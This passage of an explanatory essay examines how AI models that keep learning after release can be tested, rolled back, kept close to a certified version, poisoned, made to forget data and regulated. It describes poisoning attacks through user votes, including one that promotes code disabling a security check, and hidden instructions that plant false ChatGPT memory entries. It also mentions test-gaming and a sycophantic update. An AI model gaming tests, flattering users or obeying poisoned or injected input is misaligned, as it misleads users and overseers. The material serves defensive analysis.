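A hundred releases take 500 hours, or about three weeks, and all of them would have passed. The developer therefore also has to compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the version that outside testers examined. A limit of 1 point below the reference would stop the same decline at the eleventh release.

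Comparing a new version with a fixed reference is also easier than comparing it with the version just before it. If two successive versions get different results on 2 per cent of the test questions, it takes about 80,000 questions for a drop of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors. A drop of 10 points from the reference is obvious with 400 questions. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. By chance alone, about 2.3 per cent of comparisons will show a drop of at least two standard errors, or about 40 false alarms a year, so the developer needs fresh questions to check each alarm.

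A single total score can hide damage like the loss of performance across languages that Thede and colleagues found, so each important ability needs its own limit. Companies can also turn each failure into a regression test, which checks that the fault has not returned, and some run these tests inside the update loop, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*

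Constant testing can also make the tests less reliable. According to the Oxford analysis, a model that learns from being tested may learn to pass tests instead of becoming safer. A developer can prevent the most direct form of this problem by testing a saved copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. But if the developer discards each failing version and retrains until one passes, the released versions will increasingly be ones that happen to suit the test. The developer therefore has to hold back some questions for occasional full examinations.

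### Staged release, rollback and limits on drift

Tests of a practical size usually miss rare faults. If a new version does something harmful in one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it. In a staged release, the developer first gives the new version to a small share of users. For Cursor's Tab, 1 per cent of the traffic over five hours is about 830,000 requests, so a fault that rare would occur about 83 times.

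Somebody still has to recognise the fault, and trials can miss it. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a sample of users, and they liked it. Other faults take too long to appear, such as misfiled receipts that a bookkeeper discovers only at the end of the year. A longer trial would catch more of these, but learning from users works best when they are reacting to the current version. A one-day trial would slow a five-hour cycle to one release a day, or force the developer to train on reactions to older versions.

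Rollback means putting an earlier checkpoint back into service. It works only if the developer kept that checkpoint and can tell when the fault began. A model the size of Composer 2 takes up about 2 terabytes, so storing a full copy every five hours for a year would take about 3,500 terabytes. A developer would more likely keep occasional full copies and record only the changes between them. Going back twelve days also discards what the model usefully learned from about 58 updates. The developer can train on that feedback again, but must first find and remove whatever caused the fault, or the model will relearn the fault. If the model is an agent, restoring its weights also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending emails.

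The Oxford analysis proposes that developers log what a model learns and keep it within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, with automatic retesting if it drifts too far. One possible measure is:

drift = average over a set of prompts of KL (current model ‖ tested model)

The changes this measure can detect depend on the prompts used. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model now complies where it used to refuse. Even a very large KL of 10 on that prompt adds only 0.0001 to the average, so the developer would need a separate KL limit for dangerous requests. Limiting the size of the weight changes would not be enough, because even a rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment.

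Another Oxford proposal is to keep safety behaviour in stable parts of the network and let only the other parts learn. This may not work, because in the Cortex experiments new weights spoiled the model's earlier answers even though the old weights were frozen.

Developers might instead check inside the model that the mechanism behind its refusals still exists. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check them after every update, which would take less computation than testing thousands of prompts. It might also detect a weakening before the model's answers changed. According to the Oxford analysis, no mature tools can yet follow such features through training. The check could also miss a failure, because the mechanism might survive while the model stopped recognising the requests that should trigger it.

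### Keeping the certified file unchanged

Benchmark reports, security reviews and certificates often refer to one exact file, and any ordinary weight update produces a different one. *In-Cell Learning* describes how to teach a model new material and still recover the released file bit for bit. The method relies on quantization, which stores each weight in rounded form to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight has a code for one of 16 levels, and a block of weights shares a scale that sets the size of those levels. All values in the interval around a level round to the same code, and the method stores new knowledge in this otherwise unused interval.

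As a simplified example, suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and the file stores a weight as 0.30. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.30. The method leaves a margin of 1 per cent of the interval at each end, so the weight can move by up to 0.049:

weight in use = 0.30 + 0.049 × tanh (trained number)

The tanh function always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the weight stays between 0.251 and 0.349 and still rounds to 0.30, however long training continues. The developer distributes the learned part as a separate file, and removing it restores the original model.

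The researchers prove that rounding returns the released codes exactly, as long as the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. They also checked the result weight by weight. In a model with 8 billion weights, all 6.9 billion that the method could change rounded back correctly after each of six updates. In each of two long runs with a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion rounded back incorrectly.

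The proof applies to the file, not the model's behaviour. Users talk to the model with the learned part added, and the researchers do not claim that the original validation carries over to it. In one failed run, every weight stayed inside its interval, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, reached 2.1 million, compared with about 10 to 30 for working models in the same study. A formula for predicting the drift underestimated it by a factor of up to 383. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary adapter, kept separate, also leaves the original file untouched. Their evidence for adding the intervals is that forcing an adapter's changes into them reduced the damage to unrelated text in all 16 comparable runs that had trained properly.

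The available space also runs out. In four sequences of updates to a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update used 15 to 22 per cent of the remaining space. At 20 per cent per update, about a tenth of the original space is left after ten updates. The developer can make more space by rounding the updated model to a new 4-bit file, but that file is a new release and needs new tests. The rounding lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points. If every second update required it and the loss stayed the same, 25 updates would lower scores by about 10 points.

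It is not known whether the cycle can continue indefinitely. Over nine renewals, the scales grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off. The models also became worse at learning. In one six-task run, the recall score for newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376. The experiments used prepared texts rather than human feedback.

### Feedback given in bad faith

A model that learns from its users also learns from users who want to corrupt it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used simulated votes to study an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 200 malicious examples and 1,800 from an ordinary feedback dataset.

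In one attack, the votes promoted a false claim about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between that claim and a true statement, it chose the false claim as much as 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. In a second attack, which promoted false financial news, the rate in the same kind of test rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. In a third, the votes promoted code that switches off a security check, and the trained model wrote such code in 60 per cent of its answers to open programming requests. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the attacks.

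Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all shift the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so does not counteract them. One person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon, so the result undermines the assumption that having many users makes any individual harmless, although a popular chatbot collects far more feedback than the study used.

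The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious examples, it did not repeat the claims about the animal or the financial news. When 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it produced false content in 16 per cent of its answers. Strengthening a bad habit the model already had, such as a common programming shortcut, was easier than making it produce a new falsehood. With a second training method, the reported effect was only 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones. The researchers call this comparable to the first method, but it seems weaker.

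They tested no defences. A developer could limit how much each account contributes to an update, but an attacker can open more accounts. The developer could also divide users at random into ten groups, compute an update from each, and keep only the changes on which most groups agree. An attacker with one account would then influence only one group. But this would also discard correct lessons that only a few people can teach, such as how to avoid a rare bug, because the votes alone do not show whether a lone dissenter is an attacker or the only expert.

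Methods that learn from users' words may be easier to poison than methods that learn from votes, because they can change a model with far fewer exchanges. Nobody has measured how many false replies it would take to change a model for everyone.

Text memories have the same weakness, and in one respect they are easier to attack, because a planted note takes effect without any training. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in material ChatGPT read could add false entries to its memory of a user, so that a single successful attack affected later conversations. But an entry in a private memory affects only one person, who can open the list and delete it. A memory shared by a company would spread the entry to every colleague whose request retrieves it. A personal adapter also confines the damage to one user, but that user cannot read it to find out what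 went wrong.

### Erasing what one person taught

Suppose one of the bookkeeper's clients asks the firm to delete the records of their journeys. European data protection law gives people a right to this in many circumstances. If the assistant keeps text notes, the firm can find and erase the entries, along with any summaries or backups that repeat them. If the details are in an adapter that only this firm uses, the developer can delete the adapter and train another without that client's receipts, if the rest of the training material still exists.

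In a shared model, the developer could return to the last checkpoint from before the client's data arrived and rerun every later update without that data. If the model is updated every five hours and the data is six months old, that would mean rerunning about 875 updates. Traces of the data would still remain, because the later updates use people's reactions to answers from a model that had already learned from it.

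In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the retraining needed for a deletion by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. A deletion then required retraining only one of them. Separate adapters for separate customers apply much the same idea. Both methods give up some of what a single model could have learned from everyone's data together.

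Other unlearning methods try to remove the material by adjusting the finished weights, without retraining from an earlier point. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models treated with methods that also tried to preserve other abilities still had, on average, 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they had 83 per cent. This is probably because unlearning changed the weights so little that many of them rounded back to their old values, an effect that *In-Cell Learning* uses deliberately.

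Asking the model questions is also a poor test of whether a deletion worked. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can fail every question about a fact and still retain much of it. A company can show that it deleted a note from external memory, but when the material is stored in shared weights, it can usually show only that its own attempts to extract the material failed.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

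The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and many AI medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

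Under Article 43(4), a change that results from learning does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

A provider can't know in advance what users will teach a system, but it can set limits, such as which parts of the model may change and how far accuracy may fall for any group of people. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the European think tank CERRE interprets the exception to mean that learning from users can qualify if the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft. Providers have a reason to set wide limits, since that postpones the next assessment.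 Limits set only relative to the previous version would also permit the ten-point slide.

One of CERRE's examples shows a problem that testing each system separately would miss. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn ward staff when a patient is deteriorating. The second system sets its alarm threshold partly from the first one's risk scores. The first system's provider then makes an update, allowed under a declared plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

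Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Garrigues, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In June the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The amending law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should plan post-release monitoring.

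The exception for learning is a poor fit for general chatbots because, as CERRE points out, they have no initial conformity assessment and so no approved baseline to compare later versions with. Continual learning also makes responsibility harder to assign. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally. The original developer had taken effective precautions, another company had adapted the model for insurers, and the agent did not intend any harm. Wilf-Townsend argues that AI laboratories are convenient to regulate because they have both the expertise and the control. Learning during use would give some of that control to people without the expertise.

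The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan for software that reads scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, but the manufacturer would normally need a new application before using the software to detect a different disease.

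### Inspections and checks before release

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay with eight predictions, Patel argues that regulators should stop treating release as a special moment, because the stage between training and deployment will lose its meaning once a model changes every day. If governments want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies. He also opposes writing any safety regime into law now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year.

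Regular inspections would be useful even if weights stayed frozen, because they could cover a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Periodic inspections can miss problems that arise between visits. On a five-hour cycle, a model goes through about 146 versions in a month and 438 in a quarter, so a dangerous one could be in use for weeks before an inspection. Inspectors could examine saved versions and logs of updates afterwards, but the harm might already be done. A check before the first release is still useful because the original training gives a model most of its abilities. No frontier model is yet known to learn in its weights between releases, so for now this check examines the model users will get. Patel's argument is a good reason to add inspections, but a weak reason to drop the check before release.

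The EU already has some of the powers it would need for inspections. Under the amended Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can inspect a provider remotely or on site, enter its premises in the EU and copy its records. The Office decides when an inspection is necessary, and the law does not set a monthly or quarterly schedule.

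Personal copies would make inspections much harder. Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users if models develop according to how each person uses them. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has become dangerous. Inspectors who examine 100 at random have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a dangerous one, and they would need to examine around 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Continuous monitoring of every copy would find more, but Wilf-Townsend warns that it would intrude on users' privacy, since an adapter reflects what its user has been doing. He suggests that regulators might instead control how developers allow their models to change. This would extend the idea behind the FDA's plans for medical devices to general assistants.
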